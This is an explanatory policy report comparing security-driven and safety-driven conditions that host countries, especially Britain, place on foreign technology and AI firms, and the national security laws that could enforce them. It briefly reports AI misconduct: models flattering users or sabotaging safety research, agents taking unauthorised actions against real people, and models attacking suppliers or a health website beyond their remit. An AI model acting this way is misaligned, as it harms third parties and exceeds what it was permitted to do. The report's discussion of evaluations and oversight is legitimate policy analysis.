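# Security-motivated and safety-motivated conditions on foreign technology firms

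## Two purposes behind conditions on foreign technology firms

Governments often let a foreign technology company sell, build or operate on their territory only if it meets certain requirements. Britain has dealt with two of the concerns behind such requirements. One is distrust of another state, which might use the company to spy on a country or sabotage its networks. The other is worry about the product itself. An artificial intelligence (AI) system, for example, could help people carry out cyberattacks or do damage without anyone asking it to.

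Huawei, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest suppliers of telecoms equipment. From November 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the source code of products Huawei sold to British networks. Huawei and the British government had agreed to this to reduce the risks of the company's involvement in critical national infrastructure, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2020) listed several reasons for treating Huawei as a "high risk vendor", including poor engineering and the Chinese state's ability to use its National Intelligence Law of 2017 to order the company to act against the UK.

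In April 2026 a different group of British officials tested how well an American AI model could break into computers. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, and the testers worked for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. In 3 of 10 attempts it also finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected one might have withstood the attack. The concern was what anyone might do with such a model, not whether Washington could give Anthropic orders.

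### Hosts, conditions and agreements

The *host* is the country in which a foreign firm operates, sells or runs data centres. A *condition* is a requirement the firm must meet to enter the host, stay there or receive something from it. The host can set conditions by law, order or contract. One common form is the *mitigation agreement*, a binding agreement in which a firm accepts controls so that a government will permit a deal or operation it considers risky.

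Governments often try to manage the risks of foreign firms without imposing conditions on them. The NCSC's guidance on Huawei, for example, was non-binding advice to the phone and broadband operators that bought the equipment. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 later introduced binding powers. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* explains that ministers can use the Act to control the presence of high-risk vendors in public networks where national security requires it.

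Britain has not made that move in its testing of AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on the goodwill of developers and of the American government. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, but had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

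### Models, weights and data centres

Developers *train* an AI model by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple computing units and repeatedly adjusting the strength of the connections between the units until the outputs are good. The numbers that record those strengths, called the *model weights*, are the product of this expensive process, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that nobody can recall these "open-weight" models once they are released, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily.

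A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. A *model evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or what it tends to do. Ability and tendency are different things to measure, because a model that can attack a network may try only when a user tells it to, or may try without being told.

Training a model takes *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the software and buildings they need. So does *inference*, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Most of this happens in data centres, which are large collections of networked servers. *Hosted compute* is data-centre capacity in the host's territory on which a foreign firm trains or runs models. A firm can have millions of users in a country without any hosted compute there, because it can answer their requests from servers abroad. The host still has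 those users to protect, but there is no data centre in its territory for it to inspect.

### Why middle powers face the question

The United States can regulate Anthropic and OpenAI at home, and China can regulate its own developers. Countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia are in a weaker position because they use foreign AI or host the data centres behind it but do not lead in building it.

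*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still has some control over how people use frontier models, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. It uses the threshold in a Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. France and Canada are the boundary cases because each has a company that trains general-purpose models (Mistral AI and Cohere), but the estimated training compute of both companies' models is below the threshold.

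According to Schwab and colleagues, these countries must all govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. This probably understates the leverage of a country that hosts a lot of compute, since data centres need land, electricity and permits, and the host can attach conditions to all of them. But the rules so far are weak. Only 22% of the provisions the study catalogued are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

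Middle powers also have reason to worry about depending on a friendly state. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order came from the firm's own government, so it was not a condition in the sense used here. But it showed host countries that an ally could disrupt their access to technology, as they had feared a rival might, and gave them another reason to want conditions of their own.

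### How engineers separate security from safety

Engineers in older fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long distinguished security, which protects against deliberate harm, from safety, which protects against harm that can happen without an adversary, such as when a part fails or a design turns out to be wrong.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message *m* that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. To catch errors, she adds a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public recipe. Bob receives some message *m′*, computes its checksum and compares it with *S*. If noise has corrupted the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But if Eve intercepts the message and changes it deliberately, she can compute a new checksum for her version and send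 both to Bob, who will suspect nothing because the numbers match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a key *k* that only she and Bob know.

For governments, too, a check that works well against accidents may be worthless against an opponent who knows how it works.

 

Lin and colleagues sort AI risks by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid *unintended* harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define AI security as its resilience against *intentional* attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car can be safe on an ordinary road but easy to hack, and a medical system can protect patient records well but give biased diagnoses.

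Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, instead distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming the people, nature and property around it, while security means preventing its surroundings, which often include attackers, from harming the system. Khlaaf adds that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be unsafe, because the intention itself may lead to harm. On this view, much AI work with a security name is safety work. For example, "red teaming" is a cybersecurity term for a staged attack that tests an organisation's defences, but AI developers use it for probing a model to see what harmful things it will produce.

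The two definitions agree on simple cases and disagree on some that matter a great deal to governments. Applied to four examples, they come out like this:

| Case | By intent (Lin and colleagues) | By direction of harm (Khlaaf) |
|---|---|---|
| A model invents a drug dose and a patient takes it | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a developer's model weights | Security | Security |
| A criminal uses a model to write malicious code | Security | Safety |
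| A foreign state orders a supplier to sabotage its equipment | Security | Security for the network, safety for the equipment |

The sabotage case has two answers because the direction of harm depends on what counts as the system. The harm flows inwards if the system is the national phone network, since the supplier is then part of its hostile surroundings, and outwards if the system is the supplier's own equipment.

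### Misuse has an adversary, but usually counts as safety

A criminal using a coding model is harder to classify. Under the intent test this is a security problem, because there is an adversary, but most people who work on AI risk classify it as a safety problem. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and reserves "security" for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code.

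Lin and colleagues object to this broad usage, which they found in the previous year's edition. They trace it to the field's early years, when "AI safety" meant protecting humanity from very powerful future systems and there was little need to separate accidents from attacks. Now that the risks are more varied, they argue, lumping them together makes it harder to match each one with the right tools. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the American network-equipment company, observes that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define both terms inconsistently.

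The intent test works badly for sorting government conditions, though it is useful for research planning, because it puts a Chinese government order to Huawei in the same category as a teenager's request to a chatbot. People who misuse a model often make no technical attack and simply type a request from an ordinary account. Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards does look more like an attack, and Lin and colleagues have a point there. In either case, a government needs to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, whether the user is a spy, a fraudster or a student. This report therefore treats misuse as a safety matter.

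### Official labels and a better test

It is hard to tell the two purposes apart by the names of government bodies. AISI was the AI *Safety* Institute until the government renamed it, and much of its work would still fit the old name. Its 2026 publications include research on models that flatter their users, tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, and simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation. AISI describes its job as covering risks to both "national security and public safety".

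AISI has "security" in its name, but some of the harm it studies has no human adversary. On 28 July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving their research systems during a routine test. In a textbook safety failure, AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events across ten test runs.

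It is useful to classify each condition by the harm it is meant to prevent and who would suffer that harm. A *security condition* is meant to stop a distrusted foreign state from using the firm against the host country. A *safety condition* is meant to reduce harm from what an AI model does or enables, wherever that harm falls. Some conditions are neither, such as a requirement to hire local staff.

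A quick way to tell the two purposes apart is to imagine that the firm came from another country. If Huawei had been Finnish, Britain would still have complained about its engineering but would not have feared an order from Beijing. AISI would have worried just as much about a model that can work through a 32-step network attack if Anthropic had been Finnish. Safety was also the concern when AISI and its American counterpart tested a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the assessment measured how well the model could attack computer systems and found it well behind the leading closed models.

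Governments often describe such harm as a threat to national security, and they may be right, since a cyberattack on hospitals threatens national security whoever launches it. But a test for hacking ability is still not a security condition in the sense above, because the danger does not depend on a foreign state's hold over the firm. Other requirements have both purposes. A host that makes a developer guard its model weights against theft may want to keep a rival state from getting the model, and also to keep criminals from running a copy with the safeguards removed.

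## Who bears the harm, and whether excluding the firm ends it

A government that distrusts a foreign supplier can remove most of the danger by excluding the supplier. Excluding an AI company gives much less protection against a dangerous model, because the company can train the same model in another country and the harm can cross borders. This difference affects how much a host country gains from imposing a condition, and so whether it has a reason to impose one.

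| | Security condition | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A foreign state that can give the firm orders | The model's own behaviour, or people who misuse it |
| Victim | The host's networks, data and citizens | Anyone, in any country |
| The firm's good faith | Not enough, since even an honest firm may have to obey | Often assumed, though the firm may be wrong about its own model |
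| Success | The distrusted state cannot reach the host through the firm | The model does less harm, wherever people use it |
| What exclusion achieves | Most of the host's exposure goes | The firm goes, but the model still exists |

Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, told a Brussels conference in February 2019 that the agency would have to report any evidence of malevolence by Huawei and had not yet done so, according to PortSwigger's *Security concerns but no evidence of spying tied to Chinese vendor*. Britain later restricted Huawei anyway, partly because years of good behaviour cannot rule out a future order from Beijing.

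An AI developer may want its model to be safe and be mistaken in thinking that it is. In that case, outside testers help the developer learn something it wants to know. This shared interest has limits, because a company about to release a product has commercial reasons to interpret its test results favorably. But the testers don't have to start by assuming that the company has hidden something on a government's orders.

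*Exclusion* means banning, removing or forcing the sale of a firm's product or business. Exclusion is itself a remedy for a security concern, because once Huawei's equipment is out of a British network, Beijing cannot use it against that network. A forced sale, such as the one the United States demanded of TikTok's Chinese owner, can also work by cutting the business's tie to the distrusted state. Exclusion does little about a dangerous model. If Britain banned Anthropic, a criminal in a third country could still use Claude against British hospitals, and selling Anthropic to new owners wouldn't change the model.

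In safety matters, then, exclusion is mostly useful as a threat, and not a very convincing one, because the company knows the host would lose access to the product and keep most of the danger. The size of the host's loss depends on the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy's (2026) term in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* for the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a country can exclude a leading developer and use an alternative, but people who want to misuse a model can use the alternatives too.

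### The host's incentive in two inequalities

An *expected loss* is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing £100 million is an expected loss of £10 million.

Let *H* be the host's expected loss from a distrusted state's use of the firm, *e* the share of that loss that a security condition removes, and *c* the condition's cost to the host. The condition pays if

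*H* · *e* > *c*

A safety condition needs more terms. Suppose it would reduce expected losses worldwide by *D* if the firm complied. The host suffers only a share *s* of the world's harm, so it gets only that share of the benefit. There is also a probability *q* of *relocation*, meaning that the firm moves training or deployment to another country to avoid the condition. If relocation wipes out the whole benefit, the average reduction is (1 − *q*) · *D*, and the condition pays for the host if

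*s* · (1 − *q*) · *D* > *c*

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Invented case | Values | Benefit to whoever pays | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security condition, one host | *H* = 10, *e* = 0.6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Safety condition, one host | *D* = 100, *s* = 0.02, *q* = 0.6 | 0.02 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.8 | 5 | No |
| Safety condition, group of hosts | *D* = 100, *s* = 0.30, *q* = 0.2 | 0.30 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 | 15 | Yes |

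The single host would lose 5 to gain 0.8, so it does nothing, even though the expected benefit to the world is 40, eight times the host's loss. The main obstacle is the host's small share of the world's harm. Even if the firm were certain to stay, the host would gain only 2% of 100, which is 2. The group does better partly because its members together suffer more of the harm, and partly because a firm has fewer places to go when many hosts have the same rule. The group needs both advantages, because with a 30% share but the single host's 0.6 chance of relocation, it would lose 15 to gain 12.

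Nobody can measure *D* or *s* with much confidence, especially for kinds of disaster that have never happened. But the host itself receives the whole benefit of a security condition, and keeps it wherever the firm goes next.

So far a firm that leaves is no more dangerous than it was before. If it moves somewhere laxer, it might drop precautions that it used to take, and add an expected loss *L* to the world. The test becomes

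*s* · [(1 − *q*) · *D* − *q* · *L*] > *c*

If *L* is 50, also an invented number, the single host's benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If *L* is more than about 67, the condition makes the world more dangerous on average, because the likely harm from driving the firm away outweighs the likely gain from its compliance. The group's benefit is much less sensitive to *L*. It falls only from 24 to 21 when *L* is 50, and *L* would have to reach 150 before the condition stopped being worthwhile. But if the firm moves somewhere with similar rules, much of *D* remains and the original inequality is too pessimistic about the condition.

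### AI safety as a global public good

When one country pays for a benefit that everyone enjoys, economists call that benefit a *public good*. People can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can stop others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts public goods with club goods such as satellite networks, which exclude non-members, and common goods such as ocean fish, which run out. Its examples of global public goods include a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that an international group of scientists put AI safety in the same category in a statement from Venice.

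The security of Britain's phone network is also a public good, but a national one. The British government pays for it on behalf of the people who benefit. With a worldwide public good, each country is tempted to *free-ride*, or let others pay. Blomquist and colleagues explain that countries and companies may all underinvest in safety because they expect to benefit from others' efforts, leaving total investment below what would be best for them together.

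Free-riding can also undermine the group of hosts in the example. A member that suffers 2% of the world's harm would gain a benefit of 1.6 from the joint condition. If members split the cost of 15 in proportion to their benefits, it would pay 1, so joining is better for it than having no condition. But it would do even better by staying out if the others went ahead without it.

An exception is what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", meaning actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whether or not anyone else helps. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes play this role for AI safety. Such a country has a large *s* and a small *q* in the inequality, and the United States is the obvious candidate. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately could worsen the race between them, and that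 calling safety a shared responsibility must not excuse the leading developers and their governments. The latter point seems right given how little most other countries can do alone.

### When exclusion is incomplete

Excluding a firm may not completely end the security problem. A ban on new purchases leaves old equipment in place until operators replace it, and Britain gave its operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. An approved supplier may also buy parts or software from the banned firm. In the invented example, the condition is worthwhile only if *e* is above 0.5, so a fairly small amount of remaining equipment, parts or software would change the result.

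A hostile state can also break into a network without going through the equipment supplier. In the same Brussels speech, Martin pointed out that Russia had attacked British telecoms networks that, as far as the NCSC knew, contained no Russian equipment. The attackers looked for weaknesses in how operators designed and ran the networks. The NCSC had managed about 1,200 significant incidents by then, and the suppliers' countries of origin were not among the main causes for concern, Tech Monitor (2019) reports.

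This is a good reason to keep *H* modest and include only the losses that could come through the firm, not everything China or Russia might do. But past incidents are weak evidence about an order that Beijing might hold back until a crisis. According to Computer Weekly, the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, thought it "naïve at best" to assume that China would never try to exploit Huawei's position.

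Exclusion can also create a new risk. In remarks reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Martin argued that a market with very few suppliers is bad for cybersecurity wherever they come from, because a dominant company has less incentive to take security seriously and is a tempting target. If losing a supplier added 1 to the host's expected losses in the example, the net benefit would fall from 6 to 5 and the condition would only break even.

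These objections weaken the case for excluding a vendor, but it still differs from the AI case because a host that bans a vendor gets the full benefit of any reduction in its exposure.

### How hard it is for an AI firm to move

The chance of relocation matters a lot in these sums, and there is some evidence about it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. These are some of their estimates of the time from project approval to first operation:

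| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The biggest obstacle to new data centres is usually getting a grid connection, which can take five to seven years in the UK and up to ten in the Netherlands. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power, typically with gas turbines, so the average project starts sooner than those waits suggest. The estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues leave out the time spent finding a site and planning, as well as the year or so it takes to reach full capacity. The team has only moderate-to-low confidence in its figures for countries other than the United States.

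A one-year delay costs the American version of the data centre about $543 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, at $441 million. The site could bring in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and delay postpones that income.

This gives a host country some power over a firm that has already built there. Suppose a company has a busy data centre in Britain and no spare capacity elsewhere. Replacing it in the UAE would take 22 months even after approval, and the lost capacity would probably cost the company far more than accepting a safety test. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue more generally that a company with capital sunk in a country is easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with than one serving it from another continent.

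Before construction, the same figures give the firm the advantage. Britain is already ten months slower than the United States, and by the American figures a review that added six months would cost about $353 million. A host country that wants conditions would do better to offer faster approval in exchange. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest this for data centres that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades, and a government could add model evaluations to those conditions.

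OpenAI's plans in Britain show how little leverage a host country has over a company that has not yet built its site. In April 2026 the company paused Stargate UK, saying it would continue when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The pause is poor evidence that safety rules drive companies away, because the regulation in question concerned copyright, The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports, and OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before a stock-market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* also suggests there were wider causes.

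A bigger problem with using construction times to estimate *q* is that a firm with data centres in several countries can move a training run to another existing site by copying the data and weights there and giving the old site different work. Most middle powers also host very little frontier training. The United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, and the European Union had less than 5%. Stargate UK was due to start with 8,000 chips, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 by December 2025, so leaving Britain would hardly interrupt OpenAI's training.

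Leaving the United States would be much harder. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* concludes that Europe could not soon attract Anthropic after the company's falling-out with the Pentagon. Anthropic had about a million chips coming online through a single Amazon project, compared with roughly 57,000 in Europe's entire public AI computing network. Washington could also use export controls to cut a departing company off from its American data centres, and no other country could match the American capital markets. So *q* is probably close to zero for the United States and much higher for nearly everyone else. Leicht thinks allied democracies should aim to host a sizeable minority of the American developers' computing, so that they could threaten to switch it off.

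Firms that want a laxer jurisdiction may soon have one to move to. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre builder, expects to finish a 100-megawatt site in NEOM, a development in north-western Saudi Arabia, within 13 months, which its chief executive says would be a world record. The company plans to use the site entirely to export computing power. Semafor's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* also reports that the kingdom is investing in technology companies that agree to move some operations there.

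However, moving to the Gulf has become riskier. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. Gulf governments may still regulate lightly, but NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* says they "can no longer claim geopolitical stability". In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking of ten countries as places to invest, the UAE falls from first to sixth in a scenario with a prolonged war.

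### Rules that spread to other markets

A condition can affect products sold well beyond the country that imposes it. Companies may follow one market's rules everywhere because that is cheaper than maintaining a separate version of a product for each country. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on goods sold far outside it.

This is a fair reply, but the invented example already assumes some of it. A worldwide reduction of 100 is possible only if the firm changes its model for everyone. If it adds a filter only for British users, *D* is tiny. To justify the single host's condition, *D* would have to rise from 100 to more than 625, which would require the rule to spread to other developers or other governments to copy it.

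*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that regulatory leadership brings influence. It cites the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk that governments agreed at a British summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. In both cases, governments influenced one another, which is easier than getting a company to change a model. The paper also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that safety discoveries become public goods, so competitors can use them while racing ahead on capabilities. This makes it harder for a country to gain a strategic advantage from safety discoveries, but it also means that a discovery prompted by a condition in one country can make models safer elsewhere.

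The effect of a rule also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. Strong enough standards on both companies can leave both better off than no regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part. If that holds for real firms, a well-designed condition gives them less reason to leave. But a weak standard that covers only the specialist can backfire. This should worry middle powers, because the companies they can most easily regulate are often local ones that adapt foreign models. The game has only one regulator, so it doesn't cover cases where a developer can move to another country.

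### Harm inside the host

Some of the harm from AI occurs when the host's own residents use a model. A chatbot might tell a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, or help a local fraudster write convincing messages. A condition on selling the model in the host can reduce this harm, and the firm can't escape the condition by moving a data centre, because it would have to give up its customers there. Excluding the firm also reduces the harm, since fewer patients will ask a banned chatbot about their medicine.

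If *h* is the local harm that such a condition prevents, over and above the host's share of *D*, the test becomes

*s* · (1 − *q*) · *D* + *h* > *c*

The single host in the example would gain from its condition if *h* were more than 4.2. A value that high may well be realistic for fraud or bad medical advice, so even a country acting alone can have good reason to impose some safety conditions.

A government has less reason to expect such conditions to stop harm that comes from abroad. An OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health website in June 2026 while the company was running training exercises, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). A ban on selling OpenAI's products in Australia would probably not have prevented the breach, because the model wasn't working for an Australian customer.

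## What national security laws let a government demand

A host government needs legal authority to require an AI developer to test its models. Few countries have a law written for that purpose, but many have national security laws that let ministers block a foreign takeover or force a distrusted supplier out of a network. These laws are already in force and carry heavy penalties, so a government that wants to act quickly might try to use them for safety too.

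Five parts of each law matter here. The *trigger* is the event that allows the government to act, such as a takeover, and the *target* is whoever has to obey. The government must find some *link* between the firm and a risk before it can use the law's *remedies*. *Court review* determines how much of the decision a judge can question.

| Law | Trigger | Target | Link | Remedies | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
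| US Defense Production Act, Section 721 | Foreign takeovers, some smaller stakes, some land deals | Parties to the deal | Credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security | Conditions, prohibition, forced sale | Fair procedure, but not the president's findings |
| UK National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Gaining control of a company or an asset | Anyone the order names | A risk to national security arising from the deal | Any necessary and proportionate order | Judicial review |
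| UK Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | Ministers designate a vendor | Phone and broadband operators | Necessity for national security | Limits on using the vendor's products, or their removal | Judicial review |
| Australia's Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975 | Many purchases of companies and land, and starting some sensitive businesses | The foreign investor | Conflict with the national interest, or a national security risk | Conditions, prohibition, forced sale | Whether the decision was lawful |
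| Investment Canada Act | Large takeovers, plus almost any investment that raises security concerns | The foreign investor | No "net benefit" to Canada, or possible injury to national security | Undertakings, conditions, refusal, forced sale | Judicial review |

A host country might require a developer from a friendly country to test for dangerous capabilities before expanding a training run in a data centre there. To impose this *testing condition* under a national security law, the host needs an event that triggers the law, such as a takeover, but the developer may have built or leased the data centre without acquiring a company. The host must also link the condition to a national security risk, even though it doesn't distrust the developer's home government. And much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people abroad, whom the law isn't meant to protect.

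### Foreign-investment review in the United States

Section 721 allows the president to suspend or prohibit foreign investments that threaten national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury secretary, reviews the investments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the committee can examine foreign takeovers of American businesses, some smaller investments in sensitive ones, and certain purchases or leases of land.

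A foreign developer that builds a data centre from scratch doesn't take over an American business. The site comes under review only if it is somewhere sensitive, such as in a port or near a military base, and the rules exempt many investors from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand even then. So CFIUS usually couldn't impose the testing condition, because it would have no transaction to review. It could review the deal if the developer bought an existing data-centre company instead.

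CFIUS would then have to find a threat. The president needs credible evidence that the foreign owner might act in a way that endangers national security, and CFIUS must weigh the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences. Under its regulations, the threat depends on the investor's intent and capability to do harm. A Japanese developer with a powerful model may well have the capability, but CFIUS would struggle to find the intent.

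If a case reached CFIUS, the committee could impose "any agreement or condition" that reduces the risk. The terms TikTok offered the committee included outside inspection of the company's code. But a condition must address a risk that the deal poses to the United States. The America First Investment Policy, a memorandum President Trump issued in February 2025, also calls for mitigation agreements made up of concrete steps that companies can finish by a certain date, whereas a duty to test before every expansion would have no end date.

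Under Section 721, the government can order a hostile owner to sell a company years after buying it. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter Systems in 2020 without notifying CFIUS. Jupiter makes video-display equipment that the American military uses. CFIUS asked about the purchase in 2024 and found that a listed Chinese military company held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. In July 2025 Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter, and in February 2026 the Justice Department filed the first lawsuit ever to enforce such an order, the Congressional Research Service reports. The companies objected that nobody had shown Suirui doing anything harmful since the purchase, but on 26 May the court agreed to put Jupiter under a receiver, an independent manager who answers to the court.

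Judges have been stricter about procedure. President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell four wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy training area in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the company had a right to know about the action against it, see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The court did not consider whether the wind farms were dangerous, because the statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings.

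An AI developer in the same position could therefore point out that CFIUS had misread a test result, but it could not get a judge to rule that the danger was too small to justify the test.

### Britain's two Acts of 2021

The National Security and Investment Act applies much more widely. Ministers can review a deal in which somebody gains control of a company or an asset, and assets include land, equipment and valuable information. A right to use an asset counts as control, so a lease on a data centre can qualify. The buyer doesn't have to be foreign. Companies must notify the government of certain takeovers in sensitive sectors, including AI, but not of land deals, which ministers have to find for themselves. Ministers have five years from the deal to start a review, or six months from learning of it if that is sooner. Their published policy is to review asset deals much less often than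 takeovers.

The testing condition is hard to time because a developer can expand a training run without any new deal. Ministers can look again if the developer leases another hall of servers, since it gains the use of a new asset, but not if it runs the chips it already has for three more months. They would therefore have to attach the condition when the developer first took the lease, and write it to cover later expansions.

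The Act doesn't define national security or require a hostile state, so a friendly owner is less of an obstacle to intervention than under Section 721. But ministers must be satisfied that the risk arises from the deal itself. A developer that could train the same model in Texas would argue that its British lease adds no danger. Ministers might reply that keeping the weights in Britain makes the country a target for thieves, but that justifies better security at the site rather than tests of the model. A stronger argument would be that the British site lets the developer train something it couldn't train elsewhere, but this is hard to claim while British data centres are so much smaller than American ones.

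The Act lets ministers order people to do, or not do, particular things if the order is necessary and proportionate. An order can even cover conduct abroad by companies that do business in Britain. It could easily require a model evaluation.

The purpose must still be to protect the UK, but the courts have interpreted that broadly. In *Rehman* (2001), a deportation case about alleged support for militants in Kashmir, the House of Lords accepted that violence against another country could indirectly threaten Britain's own security. By analogy, ministers could consider an AI-assisted attack on a foreign country if its effects might reach Britain. They couldn't justify the order solely by its benefit to the rest of the world. In the earlier inequality, only the host's share *s* of the harm would count legally, although a test ordered on that basis would protect everyone.

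A developer that objected would have 28 days to seek judicial review. Its prospects would be poor if the LetterOne case is a guide. Ministers ordered LetterOne, an investment company whose owners included Russian businessmen under sanctions, to sell a British broadband firm. In 2024 the High Court upheld the order and gave ministers wide latitude on national security.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act, which Britain used against Huawei, is more limited. When ministers decide whether to designate a vendor, they may consider the quality and security of its products as well as its exposure to foreign influence. Those criteria would be useful for safety, but the orders go to operators of public networks, not to data centres that train AI models. If an operator let an AI model manage its network, ministers could perhaps designate the developer and restrict the operator's use of the model,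 but the developer could go on training models as before.

### The broader tests in Australia and Canada

Australia's Treasurer can block a foreign investment, or attach conditions to it, if it would be contrary to the "national interest". The law does not define that term, and under government policy the Treasurer considers competition, tax, the effect on the economy and community, and the investor's character, as well as security. A foreign company generally needs approval to buy vacant commercial land, or to lease it for more than five years, whatever the price, so a new data centre will often trigger a review.

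Australia's national interest test applies even to a friendly owner that can show it has no hostile intent. A Treasurer who thought an untested model might harm Australians could say so directly, without presenting the developer as a security threat. This makes the test the most natural basis for the testing condition among the five laws. Since 2021 Australia has also had a separate national security review, which covers foreign companies that start certain sensitive businesses, including some data centres that handle government data. In limited circumstances the Treasurer can reopen an approval if a security risk emerges later, so a training run that grew far beyond the original plan might prompt another review.

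Canada's "net benefit" test lets ministers weigh a broad range of matters, including jobs, productivity, technological development and competition, but it applies only to foreign takeovers of Canadian businesses above a certain size. Investors often give written undertakings in return for approval, and these could include a promise to test models. A developer that sets up a new business in Canada usually only has to notify the government, so the test would not cover a newly built data centre.

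Canada's separate national security review covers new businesses. The government can act if an investment could injure national security, and can order whatever measures it considers advisable. So to impose conditions on a new data centre, Canada would have to rely on security grounds instead of its flexible economic test. Both countries consider only their own interest or benefit, so harm to foreigners matters only if ministers think that preventing it is good for Australia or Canada.

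### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence on whether a security law can apply to a model's behaviour comes from American laws on government purchasing. In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used two of these laws against Anthropic.

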